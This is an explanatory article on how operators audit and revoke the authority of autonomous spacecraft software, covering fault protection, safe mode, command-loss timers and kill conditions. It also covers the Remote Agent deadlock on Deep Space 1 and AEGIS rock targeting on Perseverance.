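# Auditing and revoking the authority of autonomous spacecraft: data, logs and kill conditions

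## What spacecraft software is allowed to decide, and how that permission is withdrawn

An autonomous spacecraft carries software that makes some operating decisions without prior approval from the ground. It may swap a failed radio for the spare, break off an observation, choose a rock to examine or steer clear of another satellite. The operator, the organisation responsible for the spacecraft, decides in advance which actions the software may take and within which limits. These actions and limits are the software's delegated authority. The operator also needs to audit the software's decisions by reconstructing what it decided, on what inputs, and whether it had permission. If the software fails or conditions change, the operator needs a way to revoke some or all of the authority, temporarily or permanently.

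### Why operators delegate

The most obvious reason to let spacecraft software make decisions is distance. A signal between Earth and Mars takes roughly four to 24 minutes, depending on the planets' positions, so a rover could wait nearly 50 minutes for a reply to a request for instructions, according to Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*. Farther out, the wait can be more than a day. When Voyager 2 had a problem in 2020, about 18.5 billion kilometres away, NASA said its engineers needed about 34 hours to learn whether a command had worked, because the signal took about 17 hours each way.

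Nearby spacecraft also lose contact with Earth. In April 2026 the Orion capsule of NASA's Artemis II mission lost contact for roughly 40 minutes as it passed behind the Moon, and four days later the plasma around it during re-entry cut the link again. For most robotic missions, the more common gap is between passes, the periods when a ground station can reach the spacecraft. NASA's *Onboard Systems*, a chapter of the agency's introduction to spaceflight, notes that a mission rarely has constant tracking and that a spacecraft may turn its antenna away from Earth to gather data. While out of contact, the spacecraft stores its telemetry, the measurements and status messages meant for the ground.

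Engineers still have to interpret telemetry after it arrives. Diagnosing a fault involves comparing hundreds of data products with archived records and design documents, according to Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, an account from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions. Morgan also considers continuous monitoring from Earth impractical because antenna time and round-the-clock staff cost too much.

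JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), which states the laboratory's preferred practice, allows software to respond to a fault on its own only where the ground cannot feasibly or practically respond, or where action is needed within two weeks of detecting the failure. People always diagnose the fault and return the spacecraft to normal operations. Eurasia Review recommends the same restraint for more capable software, through a mandate that names the permitted area or trajectory, the classes of action, the reserves the software must not touch and the decisions that need fresh approval. Under such a mandate, a rover that loses track of its position and recovers it by approved checks may drive on within its approved corridor, but it may not enter ground whose hazards nobody has assessed. A mandate that is too tight can make a spacecraft miss a rare geological event, which may be over before the next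 instruction arrives.

### The European autonomy levels

Europe has a common scale, from E1 to E4, for how much of a mission's normal work is done on board the spacecraft. It appears in *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which the European Space Agency (ESA), national agencies and industry associations agree on engineering rules.

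At E1, controllers on the ground run normal operations in real time, and the spacecraft stores commands only for safety. For example, a controller switches on a camera during a pass, checks the telemetry and then sends the next command.

At E2 the spacecraft carries out a plan that people wrote beforehand. Cassini, the Saturn probe, followed such a plan when it flew past Jupiter in 2000. NASA reproduces two lines of it, one for the cameras and one for an ultraviolet spectrometer, each tied to a count of the onboard clock. The software's only authority was to issue each command at its assigned count.

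At E3, events on board can also trigger a command or start a stored procedure, so nobody can tell from the plan alone what the spacecraft will do that day. For example, an instrument might cut its high voltage when background radiation gets too high, a case ECSS mentions as a protective action.

At E4 the operator supplies goals, and the software plans and re-plans how to reach them. *LLMSat* (2024), a design for a spacecraft agent built on a language model, describes an advanced goal-oriented spacecraft as one that adjusts its trajectory based on sensor data or chooses its next experiments based on earlier results. The paper puts a complete overhaul of the mission plan at a separate, higher level. E4 covers both levels, so it is a rather coarse label for an operator who wants to know what the software might do next.

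The E-levels also don't specify who approves a plan. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025) classifies onboard software on that basis. At level 3, the software handles faults without approval but submits mission-level plans to the ground. At level 4, it carries out such plans and reports them, and operators regularly review its decisions. At level 5, it sets its own mission parameters and reports on request. The step from 3 to 4 matters most for an audit, because people no longer see the plan before the spacecraft acts on it and can review it only through the record.

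### Fault protection

Software can still have great power over a spacecraft at E1, because ECSS treats fault handling separately from normal operations. Fault protection is the software and hardware that detects a failure and responds with commands engineers prepared in advance.

The JPL design, as Morgan describes it, begins with a monitor, a small routine that compares one measurement with a threshold. The monitor usually counts consecutive out-of-bounds readings and requests a response only when the count passes a set limit. Engineers call this a persistence filter. It keeps a brief disturbance from triggering a response and can give another routine time to catch the fault first. Each monitor and each response has a software flag that determines whether it is active, and operators on the ground can change these flags.

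Cassini's protection against a power failure shows the full sequence from detection to safe state. The spacecraft drew its electricity from three radioisotope generators. If one had shorted out, the voltage would have dropped below a set threshold and stayed there for a set time. The power system would then have isolated all three generators, shed every non-essential load, regained a steady voltage, switched the essential hardware back on and set three status flags. Once the main computer was running, its monitor would have read the flags, reconnected the healthy generators and put the spacecraft into a safe state.

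A false reading can start such a chain as easily as a true one. JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode* reports that, after the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter rebooted unexpectedly, engineers identified one possible cause as a cosmic-ray hit that produced a wrong voltage reading for nine microseconds. The orbiter was behind Mars at the time, so no controller could have stepped in. ECSS now forbids monitors of this kind from triggering on a single sample.

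A fault response interrupts the running command sequence only if the two are incompatible, Morgan explains. In that case, a non-critical sequence ends, and the spacecraft does not restart it. A critical sequence, such as the one that fires the engine to enter orbit, waits for the response to finish and then resumes. During these critical events, JPL reverses its usual priorities and puts completing the event above the spacecraft's safety, because there may be no second chance.

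Europe's written requirements are stricter. ECSS does not let any normal operation depend on disabling the safest fallback modes, and it explicitly applies the same rule to critical operations. The ground can still disable entry into those modes as a last resort, but there must be a mechanism to guard against doing so by accident, such as requiring one command to unlock the function and a second to disable entry. Each mission tailors the standard to its needs, so these requirements bind a project only as far as it adopts them.

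### Safe mode

Safe mode is the broadest of the common fault responses. It is a minimal state in which the spacecraft maintains power, temperature and radio contact while it waits for instructions from the ground. According to JPL, the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter enters safe mode when it senses a condition for which it has no more specific response.

The steps for entering safe mode vary little between missions. The spacecraft turns off non-essential equipment, adopts an attitude that keeps temperatures within limits, puts its hardware in a safe state, usually switches to a low-gain antenna, which needs less exact pointing, and sets up both the uplink (the radio path for commands) and the downlink. It also terminates the running command sequence, so the plan loses its authority even if it had nothing to do with the fault. When these aims conflict, JPL ranks safe hardware first, then the uplink,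 then the downlink, since an operator that can only send commands is better placed than one that can only listen.

JPL asks for the state to last at least two weeks. ECSS lets each mission set the duration, but for deep space it recommends ten days more than the longest period in which the Sun blocks the radio link.

Planetary spacecraft routinely enter safe mode. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019) drew on a database of 240 safe-mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, an average of more than eleven each. Entering safe mode usually means losing observing time. Juno, in orbit around Jupiter, entered it twice during one close pass in April 2025, about an hour before the nearest point and again 45 minutes after it. Its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby, according to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*. New Horizons entered safe mode ten days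 before it reached Pluto in July 2015. SpaceNews reported that contact returned after 81 minutes through the backup computer, but that recovery could take one to several days, partly because a signal took nine hours to make the round trip.

### The command-loss timer

Monitors check for problems on the spacecraft, while the command-loss timer responds to a lack of commands from Earth. Each command that arrives resets the timer to a fixed value, a week in NASA's example, and the countdown starts again. If it reaches zero, the spacecraft acts as though its receiver or another part of the command path had failed.

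Cassini's version, which Morgan describes in detail, first ran the safe-mode response and pointed the main antenna at the Sun. It then waited 15 hours so that controllers could try to make contact. If no command arrived, it began swapping radio units for their spares, pausing for five to seven hours after each group of commands, and at the end of the cycle it switched to the second main computer. Other fault responses on JPL spacecraft disable themselves after their final action to prevent endless repetition, but this one kept repeating until a command arrived. It then stopped, reset the timer and left the spacecraft in whatever configuration had worked.

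A command-loss timer's first action determines whether other software keeps its authority. Cassini's timer first put the spacecraft into safe mode, which also ended the running plan. ECSS requires a recovery after a set time without commands, which operators on the ground can adjust, but it allows that recovery to be either a reconfiguration of the radio system or a recovery of the whole spacecraft. If the timer affects only the radios, a faulty planner keeps its authority. Neither design tests the quality of the software's decisions, so a planner can keep making bad choices indefinitely as long as commands keep arriving.

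### Four ways to withdraw authority

*A ground command* is the most precise way to withdraw permission. ECSS requires that operators on the ground be able to enable and disable each autonomous function individually, so they can, for example, stop automatic thruster firings and leave thermal control running. A ground command is also the only method that lets people weigh evidence nobody foresaw, but it needs a working link and enough time.

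*Expiry after a set time* needs no communications link. The command-loss timer is the common form, though it measures the time since the last command, not the age of a permission. The ECSS rules also limit stored schedules. When a schedule is turned back on, it must not send commands whose time passed while it was off. A proposal in Eurasia Review would go further and have every mission declare before launch how each local permission expires, or shrinks, once the facts behind it no longer hold. Expiry is crude because it withdraws authority whether or not the software is working well.

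*An onboard monitor* can withdraw permission fastest and can do so selectively, but it covers only conditions that engineers anticipated and sensors can measure. Examples include guardrails, which block or replace commands that would break a limit, and watchdogs that raise an alarm when a neural network is likely to perform badly. JPL's designs assume one fault at a time, and JPL does not require them to protect against operator errors or, usually, design errors. The single-fault assumption keeps the software simple, but the monitors may not cover a mistake in the decision software itself.

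*Irreversible termination* permanently ends the flight or the spacecraft's ability to act. Rockets carry systems that destroy the vehicle if it strays off course. For satellites, ECSS requires a means of completely deactivating the spacecraft at the end of its life, in a way that no onboard action can reverse. Termination needs stronger evidence than a reversible action because it can't be undone after a false alarm. JPL already applies this principle to less drastic steps. It requires independent detections to agree before a response starts if a false alarm would cause an irreversible hardware swap or cancel a critical sequence, and one bad sensor could trigger that alarm.

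A kill condition is a condition that people set in advance and that, when met, ends the software's authority or the flight without a new human decision. Expiry, monitor trips and automatic termination can all serve as kill conditions. A ground command is never one, because somebody has to decide to send it.

### Who may restore authority

If software can switch itself back on after a reboot or a change of mode, the operator has only paused it, and the fault that led to the revocation may still be there. For normal operations, ECSS requires a function that the ground disabled to stay off until the ground enables it, even after a routine change of mode. This rule does not cover safe mode, for which the ground has separate switches, so an operator that distrusts a function used in both normal operations and safe mode has to disable it in both.

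Ground controllers also control recovery from safe mode. Some missions have a survival mode below safe mode, in which radio contact may be intermittent. The software may move the spacecraft from survival mode to safe mode on its own, unless the ground has forbidden it. It can therefore restore contact without the ground's help, but it cannot resume the mission's plan.

Restoring authority after a long silence is hazardous because the spacecraft may have moved, used fuel or changed configuration, so a command that was right when sent may be wrong when it arrives. Eurasia Review proposes that, before any consequential instruction takes effect, the ground and the spacecraft establish which commands the spacecraft carried out, which permissions expired and which configuration is active. This check is sensible, but it adds a delay when an operator may be in a hurry to revoke authority.

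### How long a ground revocation takes

The time from the start of a fault to the moment when a ground command stops the software is a sum of five parts:

T = telemetry travel time + human decision time + wait for a pass + command travel time + onboard execution time

Telemetry travel time here starts when the fault occurs, so it includes any time the data are stored before the spacecraft can send them.

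If a Mars rover is 20 light-minutes from Earth, a ground station is already in contact, and controllers take ten minutes to decide, a command reaches the rover 50 minutes after it sends the telemetry that prompted it. This is a minimum, because it excludes any wait for a communications pass and the time the rover needs to execute the command. Confirmation takes another 20 minutes to reach Earth.

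For a satellite in low orbit, the signal delay is negligible, and most of the delay comes from waiting for the satellite to pass over a ground station. With one ground station, a 95-minute orbit and a ten-minute pass, data about a fault that occurs just after a pass ends reach the ground 85 minutes later. If the controllers again need ten minutes to decide, the pass ends before they can send a command, and the command has to wait another 85 minutes, for a total of three hours. The satellite does not come within range of a single station on every orbit, because the Earth turns beneath it. If the fault occurs at the start of an eight-hour gap between passes, the total rises to more than nine and a half hours.

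| | Mars, 20 light-minutes | Low orbit, station in view on the next orbit | Low orbit, eight-hour gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry travel, with storage | 20 min | 85 min | 480 min |
| Human decision | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Wait for a pass | 0 | 85 min | 85 min |
| Command travel | 20 min | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Onboard execution | 0 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) |
| Total | at least 50 min | about 3 h | about 9 h 35 min |

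On these assumptions, a satellite a few hundred kilometres up is harder to stop than a rover on Mars. More ground stations or a relay satellite would shorten the waits. If controllers decided within five minutes, they could use the same pass, and the three hours would fall to one and a half. Ground software can also make some of the decisions. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) sets out a scale for ground systems on which software at level 3 and above acts on faults without human approval. This saves minutes but delegates authority a second time, so the ground software also needs limits and an audit.

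Any harm that develops faster than T needs an onboard kill condition, because a command from Earth would arrive too late. Morgan gives the example of a valve on Cassini sticking open after a routine pressure increase. Signals from Saturn took well over an hour to reach Earth, so the tank pressure could have reached a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading arrived. Even an instant decision on the ground would then have been too late.

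The kill condition has a delay, which is the length of the persistence filter plus the response time. This delay also has to be shorter than the time it takes for the harm to occur. A longer filter reduces false alarms but leaves less time to act. Engineers also have to choose what takes over once the software loses its authority. A rover can stop and wait, but a capsule in re-entry needs a fallback that keeps steering.

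### Three questions for every case

Whether an operator can judge and control such software depends on what the spacecraft recorded, which data the software could use, and what could stop it.

The existing rules on record-keeping are written for faults. JPL requires enough information to reconstruct the order of events after an anomaly, including at least the identity and time of each monitor and response that was active. It treats the measurement that triggered the response as desirable but not required. ECSS requires every anomaly report to include the input data. Neither list includes the alternatives that a planner rejected, which a full decision record would contain.

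ECSS restricts autonomous functions to valid readings. Its example of an invalid reading is an old value left over from a unit that is now off. Such a value can look normal, and software that acts on it may do harm even when it follows its rules correctly.

Besides a list of the switches that could have stopped the software, an auditor needs to know whether each one would have worked in the time available and with the communications link in the state it was in, and who could have turned the software back on.

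## Remote Agent on Deep Space 1: finding out why the software stopped

NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies in flight. One of them was Remote Agent, software from NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL that could plan the probe's activities, carry out the plan and respond to faults. Remote Agent controlled the spacecraft for about 35 hours over two sessions in May 1999. Less than a day into the first session, it failed to shut down the ion engine and stopped issuing commands. Engineers found the probable cause the same day, and three days later they gave the software control again without repairing it.

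### Planner, executive and diagnosis

Operators gave Remote Agent goals instead of a timed list of commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists only two goals for the flight: spend an hour a day determining the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

The planner turned these goals into a schedule. Determining the orbit required pictures of asteroids, so the planner queried the navigation software for suitable targets, scheduled the pictures and added the turns needed to point the camera. Its planning model of the spacecraft contained the operating rules, such as a ban on taking pictures while the engine was thrusting. Each plan took 50 to 90 minutes to compute.

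The executive carried out the plan by breaking each task into individual commands. It ran several threads, which are strands of a program that run side by side. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues explain in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* that each timeline in the plan, such as the camera's or the engine's, had its own thread. Tasks had flexible start and end times, so a thread often had to wait for something elsewhere to finish.

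The diagnosis module, Livingstone, compared the executive's commands with the sensor readings. If the executive had commanded a device to switch off but current was still flowing, Livingstone inferred that the switch was still on and could suggest repeating the command. When no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft in a standby state and requested a new plan. Operators could also correct Livingstone's estimate of the spacecraft's state, for example by indicating that a sensor was faulty.

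Remote Agent had authority over the ion engine, the camera, navigation, the probe's attitude and some power switches. Its planner could choose only attitudes that kept the solar panels facing the Sun. In March 1999 the project also barred the software from switching off the camera, because of concerns about temperature, and capped thrusting at 12 hours to keep the probe on course for an asteroid flyby in July.

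### One interface and one switch

Every message between Remote Agent and the rest of the flight software passed through a small program called the manager. The manager was on board at launch, and the team uploaded Remote Agent later.

The manager responded to three control messages. "Start" unpacked the software and gave it control, "stop" ended a session cleanly, and "abort" killed the process if something went wrong. Whenever Remote Agent was off, the manager discarded all messages meant for it, so the other flight programs did not have to check whether it was running.

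According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the manager ended a session by first cutting all communication between Remote Agent and the flight software, then stopping the program. This order revoked Remote Agent's ability to command the spacecraft even if the program failed to shut down. Nayak and colleagues report that this tight control helped convince the project that ground controllers could easily take the spacecraft back.

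A single command from the ground or the onboard fault protection could stop Remote Agent. Engineers set Remote Agent's fault thresholds slightly lower than those of the fault protection, so Remote Agent had the first chance to fix a problem. Taking too long was a kill condition, and the fault protection would then terminate Remote Agent and deal with the fault itself.

The switch cut off messages to prevent new commands, but it did not undo old ones, so an engine that was already running would need a separate command to stop it. The switch also did not protect the spacecraft from a bad command sent before anyone used it. The team tried to prevent such commands before the flight by having engineers review traces of the planned scenarios and by automatically checking the commands against the flight rules. It also ran a script that deliberately used up memory, processor time and downlink capacity,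 because hogging resources was the other way Remote Agent could harm the spacecraft.

### The engine that stayed on

The team had planned to start with a 12-hour trial in which Remote Agent would only execute a plan made on the ground. But on 6 May a fault sent the probe into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. To save time, the team skipped the trial and went straight to a two-day experiment with onboard planning.

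A packet confirmed the start at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. Soon afterwards, the planner's search unexpectedly took a different path from the one in the previous day's ground test, though the resulting plan was correct. Engineers later found that the file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the file on the test computer, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues count this as evidence that the planner could cope with late changes. The mismatch also means that the operators had approved the session without knowing exactly which data the software would use.

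The experiment then went smoothly for many hours. The team simulated a camera switch stuck in the on position, and Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for it. The probe turned to photograph asteroids, which interrupted contact with Earth, and then started its ion engine.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not shut the engine down as expected. The part that issued commands had stopped, while other parts were still running. The spacecraft was safe, so the team left the software running during the investigation, according to a JPL status report reproduced in SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). Controllers retrieved diagnostic data, then halted the experiment with a ground command at 4:10 p.m.

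The team stopped the software more than nine hours after noticing the fault. They spent most of that time investigating, which they could do because an ion engine pushes gently and the probe was in no apparent danger. Distance added very little to the delay, since a signal took only a little over five minutes each way to cross the roughly 96 million kilometres to the probe. Stopping the software at once would have limited the extra thrust, but the team would have lost the chance to examine the program while it was still stuck.

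The onboard kill condition did not end the session during those hours. Remote Agent's components sent regular "heartbeat" messages, but these showed only that the software was running, not that it was making progress. The executive could also abandon a plan when a task missed a hard deadline, but the telemetry showed no such abort. A separate monitor that compared the engine's state with the latest shutdown time the plan allowed could have caught the fault without relying on a person to notice it.

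### What the telemetry revealed

Remote Agent sent a packet for every significant event. The packets reported the planner's progress, the start of each step in the plan, changes in the diagnosed state of the hardware, and messages between Remote Agent's parts or between them and the flight software. The packets used an average of 10 bits per second, about 0.25 per cent of the downlink rate at the time.

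According to the telemetry appendix by Bernard and colleagues, packet streams 9 and 10 and channels W-500 to W-570 carried the live data on Remote Agent. Ordinary spacecraft channels carried the status of the ion engine, the power system, attitude control and the data bus. Stream 45 carried the log files, which held the plans and a detailed trace of their execution. The log was about one megabyte, and the spacecraft sent it only at the end of the experiment or on request.

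On the ground, a tool called PacketView displayed each packet as a line of coloured text. The telemetry quickly showed that Remote Agent was still running, had not aborted its plan, and had not simply failed to send one command. It must have stopped executing the plan in a way that nobody had anticipated. The executive still accepted simple commands from the ground, and the team used them to get more information.

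The other tools were of mixed value. ExecView drew the plan as timelines and marked overdue tasks, which suited this fault, but its developers had built it for debugging on the ground and had not allowed for lost packets. Many packets could be interpreted only with earlier ones, so after a gap ExecView sometimes showed the wrong state of the plan. PacketView at least marked the gaps, which it detected from breaks in the packet numbers. A third tool, Stanley, showed the condition of the hardware, using a copy of Livingstone on the ground to fill in what the telemetry left out.

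The event packets also did not record the order in which the executive's threads had run, and the fault turned out to involve that order. Engineers began the diagnosis at about 7 a.m., and by late Tuesday afternoon they had traced the fault to a flaw in the code that executed the plan.

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) gives the software much of the credit for the diagnosis and quotes Nicola Muscettola, one of its developers, as saying that it provided a list of possible reasons for the bug. This is rather generous, because Remote Agent supplied good evidence but people made the diagnosis. Livingstone's models covered switches, sensors, thrusters and other hardware, and the fault was in the executive's own code.

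Published sources differ on how long the software was in control. JPL gives 29 hours for the first session and six for the second. The appendix by Bernard and colleagues gives start and end times for the first session that are 38 hours apart, and Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, gives a total of about 48 hours for both. The longer figures may include preparation time. To determine whether Remote Agent had permission to send a particular command, an auditor would need the exact times its authority began and ended.

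### How two threads can stop each other

The fault was a deadlock, in which two threads each wait for a signal that only the other can send. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reproduces the faulty code in simplified form. A thread checked a counter to see whether a new event had arrived. If the counter had not changed, the thread went to sleep until the next event. An event that arrived in the tiny gap between the check and the sleep went unnoticed.

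In a simple example, two threads, A and B, take turns. Each does some work, signals the other and sleeps until it gets a signal back. B's signals raise a counter, which now stands at 4.

| Step | Usual order | Order that causes a deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A checks the counter, finds 4 and sees nothing new | A checks the counter, finds 4 and sees nothing new |
| 2 | A goes to sleep | B raises the counter to 5 and sends a signal, but A is not yet asleep, so the signal wakes nobody |
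| 3 | B raises the counter to 5 and sends a signal | B goes to sleep until A signals |
| 4 | A wakes up, does its work and signals B | A goes to sleep until B signals |

In the right-hand column, A acts on a check that is already out of date. A second check of the counter would return 5, but A never makes one because it is asleep. Neither thread has crashed, and the rest of the program can keep running.

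The remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt. If A checks the count and goes to sleep within one critical section, B's signal must come either before the check, in which case A reads the new count, or after A is asleep, in which case the signal wakes it.

### Why 3,000 ground runs missed the bug

Muscettola said the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this bug. A standard statistical rule would then put the chance of failure in the next run at no more than about one in a thousand, with 95 per cent confidence, but the rule assumes that the next run resembles the earlier ones, and the flight differed from them.

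The test counts reported by Bernard and colleagues add up to roughly 3,400 runs in the formal programme, counting every repeat. Nearly half of these tested the planner alone on a workstation, so they could not have revealed a fault in the executive. Most of the others used fast, simple simulators. Only about 30 ran with the actual flight software on the more realistic test computers, which were in heavy demand and could not run faster than real time. On one of these computers, the team managed ten tests in four weeks.

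Havelund and colleagues report that the bug did not appear in more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight system testbed. Ordinary tests do not control the order in which threads run, which depends on small details such as what else the computer is doing. Repeating a test may therefore produce the harmless order thousands of times.

In 1997, Havelund's group at Ames checked part of Remote Agent's executive with a model checker, a tool that works through every possible order of events in a simplified model of a program. The group found five errors, including a gap between a check and a sleep just like the one that later stopped the software in flight. It suggested closing the gap with a critical section. However, the exercise was meant to evaluate the method, not to approve the software for flight, and programmers did not write the code that failed in flight until after the exercise had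 ended.

After the failure, the same group tried to find the bug without help from the flight team. The researchers received the code on a Friday, picked out about 700 suspicious lines and by Sunday morning had a model that showed the deadlock. They knew that the problem involved communication between two processes, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997, so the test was not completely blind. It still showed that the method could have caught the error before launch if somebody had applied it to the right code.

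Model checking also has limits. The 1997 exercise took about twelve person-weeks of modelling for a small part of the software, and a simplified model can leave out the detail that causes a failure. Chien notes that most of the later autonomous spacecraft software he surveyed relied mainly on testing and human review, although the Curiosity rover team used a model checker on critical multithreaded code. He objects to relying on tests because they can reveal bugs but cannot prove that none remain, and this general objection applies well to Remote Agent.

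### Six more hours without a fix

When controllers stopped the first session, Remote Agent had met about 70 per cent of its test objectives. Overnight, in about ten hours, the team built and tested a patch for the deadlock and a six-hour session to cover the remaining objectives. It took both to the project meeting on Wednesday. The project approved the session but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough.

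The project returned authority to software with a known bug because the patch was also risky. It would have changed the part of the program that executed every plan, and a mistake there could have caused a worse failure than the bug. Such risks had made the project steadily more wary of late changes. A review board had rejected 18 of the 66 changes that engineers proposed from January 1999 onwards, including six of the last ten. The board often preferred to fly the existing code and avoid the conditions that would trigger a bug.

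The team argued from its experience with the ground computers that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in six hours. This was the weakest part of the case, because those computers had given no warning of the first deadlock, which occurred within 20 hours of flight. The flight itself did not support calling the risk very low either. If the risk per hour was constant, one failure in 20 hours implies a chance of about 26 per cent in the next six, although with only one failure the 95 per cent range runs from under 1 per cent to about two thirds. The risk also depended more on how many times the threads exchanged signals than on the number of hours.

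The team had better evidence that a second deadlock would do little harm. The first had stopped the software from issuing commands but had not made it issue wrong ones. The planner's limits kept the solar panels facing the Sun, so a frozen plan was unlikely to leave the probe without power. Controllers had just shown that they could end a session from the ground, and engineers now knew what the failure looked like in the telemetry. They had also tested a contingency procedure that would let them complete most of the remaining objectives if the deadlock returned. The team had taken a similar precaution before the first session, according to Nayak and colleagues. It had accepted that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5 per cent of possible start times and had prepared a procedure for that case.

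These points make the decision reasonable for a short, closely supervised experiment, but they would not justify giving the same software control for months, or during a manoeuvre in which a few hours of silence could lose the spacecraft. The team had also diagnosed only one deadlock. The same programming mistake had now appeared in two parts of the executive, and nobody had shown that the rest of the executive was free of it.

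The second session began on Friday morning, and the deadlock did not return. Remote Agent handled three more simulated faults, in an electronics unit, a sensor and a thruster, and the team met its remaining objectives. But a different fault appeared when Remote Agent tried to start the ion engine. A message about the engine's state was lost between the flight software and the manager, and Remote Agent's model of the engine no longer matched the engine's actual state.

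The developers had known that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages. Resending each reading at regular intervals would have let it correct its estimate of the spacecraft's state, but they had judged this beyond the scope of the experiment. The mismatch proved harmless. JPL did not mention it in its June release, and Bernard and colleagues reported the following year that the cause of the message loss was still unknown.

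## Perseverance: which data and choices a rover's software is given

Remote Agent had broad authority over Deep Space 1, but only for a short time. The software on NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero crater on Mars in February 2021, has narrower tasks, and operators have relied on some of it for years. One program picks rocks for a laser to analyse, another steers around obstacles, and a third, in regular use since February 2026, works out the rover's position. Operators control these programs mainly by deciding which data each one receives and which options it may choose from.

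### How AEGIS picks a rock

SuperCam, an instrument on the rover's mast, fires a laser at rocks a few metres away and analyses the light from the plasma this creates. Each laser point covers only a millimetre or two, so the aim has to be precise. Operators usually choose targets from pictures the rover took after its last drive. They normally send commands once per sol, or Martian day, so the rover often finishes a drive with hours of daylight and power left but no targets.

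JPL wrote AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) to use this time. It first ran on the Opportunity rover in 2010, and the Curiosity team has used it routinely since 2016. Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument*, describe the Perseverance version, which works in six steps:

1. The rover takes a stereo picture with its navigation cameras, in a direction that operators chose beforehand.
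2. An algorithm called Rockster finds sharp edges in the picture and joins them into closed outlines, each of which may be a rock.
3. AEGIS measures the properties of each outlined object, including its size, brightness, shape and distance.
4. It discards objects that fail the filters, such as rocks that are too small or beyond the laser's range.
5. It ranks the rest by how well they match the properties that scientists want.
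6. It marks the position of one or more of the top-ranked targets, and SuperCam measures them immediately or later.

The settings for finding, filtering and ranking targets make up the scene profile, which operators can change with each set of commands. Perseverance's default profile favours pale outcrop, because rock that is still in place is usually paler than the loose material around it. In a picture with a pale slab of bedrock, a dark boulder and a bright pebble, AEGIS would discard the pebble as too small and rank the slab above the boulder. Without the slab, it would choose the boulder.

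If the only rocks are small and dark, AEGIS may outline a patch of pale soil between them and choose that. Francis and colleagues report that this happens in a small minority of cases. When it does, the software has followed its settings correctly but measured something the scientists did not prefer, so an auditor needs the scene profile as well as the result. If nothing passes the filters, the software marks no target and the rover skips the measurement.

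AEGIS can also adjust an aim that people have chosen. According to JPL, the mast's pointing is uncertain by about two milliradians, or a centimetre at a distance of five metres. Many mineral veins on Mars are less than half a centimetre wide. On Curiosity, AEGIS can take a close-up picture, find the vein and correct the aim by a few milliradians.

### Where the laser may point

Pointing SuperCam too close to the Sun can damage it, and its laser could damage the rover. AEGIS therefore rules out targets in unsafe directions, using the Sun's current position and the actual positions of the rover's arm and suspension. The rover's main flight software then separately checks every command, whether it comes from AEGIS or from people, and does not fire the laser if the beam would cross the rover or a safety margin around it.

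The first layer keeps AEGIS from wasting a measurement by triggering the second, which is a guardrail. Francis and colleagues report that no AEGIS operation on Perseverance had triggered the guardrail by September 2024. This is good evidence that the first layer works, but little evidence about the guardrail, which has never had to stop an AEGIS mistake on Mars.

A safe target can also become unsafe after AEGIS has chosen it, for example if the arm moves in front of the laser. The software checks again just before the measurement and withdraws permission to fire at the target if the arm or wheels have moved, even if little time has passed.

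### How often AEGIS finds the right material

The published accuracy figures come from Curiosity, whose laser instrument is called ChemCam. Before AEGIS, the Curiosity team sometimes fired the laser at a preset angle after a drive. About half of these shots hit soil, according to JPL's *Laser-Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science*.

The first major evaluation, *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017), covers 2.5 kilometres of driving into new terrain. It reports how often AEGIS chose the material that scientists most wanted and compares this with the rate expected without AEGIS. JPL gives later figures for roughly the first four years of use.

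| Curiosity data | Measure | With AEGIS | Without AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 km of new terrain | Most desired material | over 93% | about 24% (expected) |
| First four years | Preferred material | over 86% | under 20% |
| First four years | Any outcrop or rock | over 90% | under 40% |

The 24 per cent is an estimate of what blind targeting would have hit, not the result of a trial that alternated between the two methods. A moderate error in the estimate would not change the conclusion, because the gap is so wide. But the measure covers only the type of material, so it doesn't show whether AEGIS chose the most interesting rock in view.

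The Perseverance figures measure how much the team uses AEGIS, not how accurate it is. During a 2.44-kilometre drive over 83 sols, the team included AEGIS in 45 of 48 plans. SuperCam measured 112 targets in that period, half chosen by AEGIS and half by the human team. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 293 targets on Perseverance and 596 on Curiosity, according to JPL. Scientists would probably have stopped using AEGIS if it often chose badly, but it may not be as accurate on Perseverance as on Curiosity, because the instrument and terrain are different.

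### Checking a choice and leaving AEGIS out

SuperCam photographs each rock up close before and after the laser fires, so the team can see what it hit. Each target also gets its own name. NASA's *Perseverance’s SuperCam Uses AEGIS For the First Time* (2022) shows a close-up of AEGIS_0442B, the second rock the software chose on sol 442, and a wider view that labels both targets. Published examples from Curiosity also outline the rejected candidates in blue and the retained ones in red, with the top two shaded. These images are close to a full decision record because they include the alternatives. An auditor also needs the original picture, because a good rock that Rockster failed to outline would appear only there.

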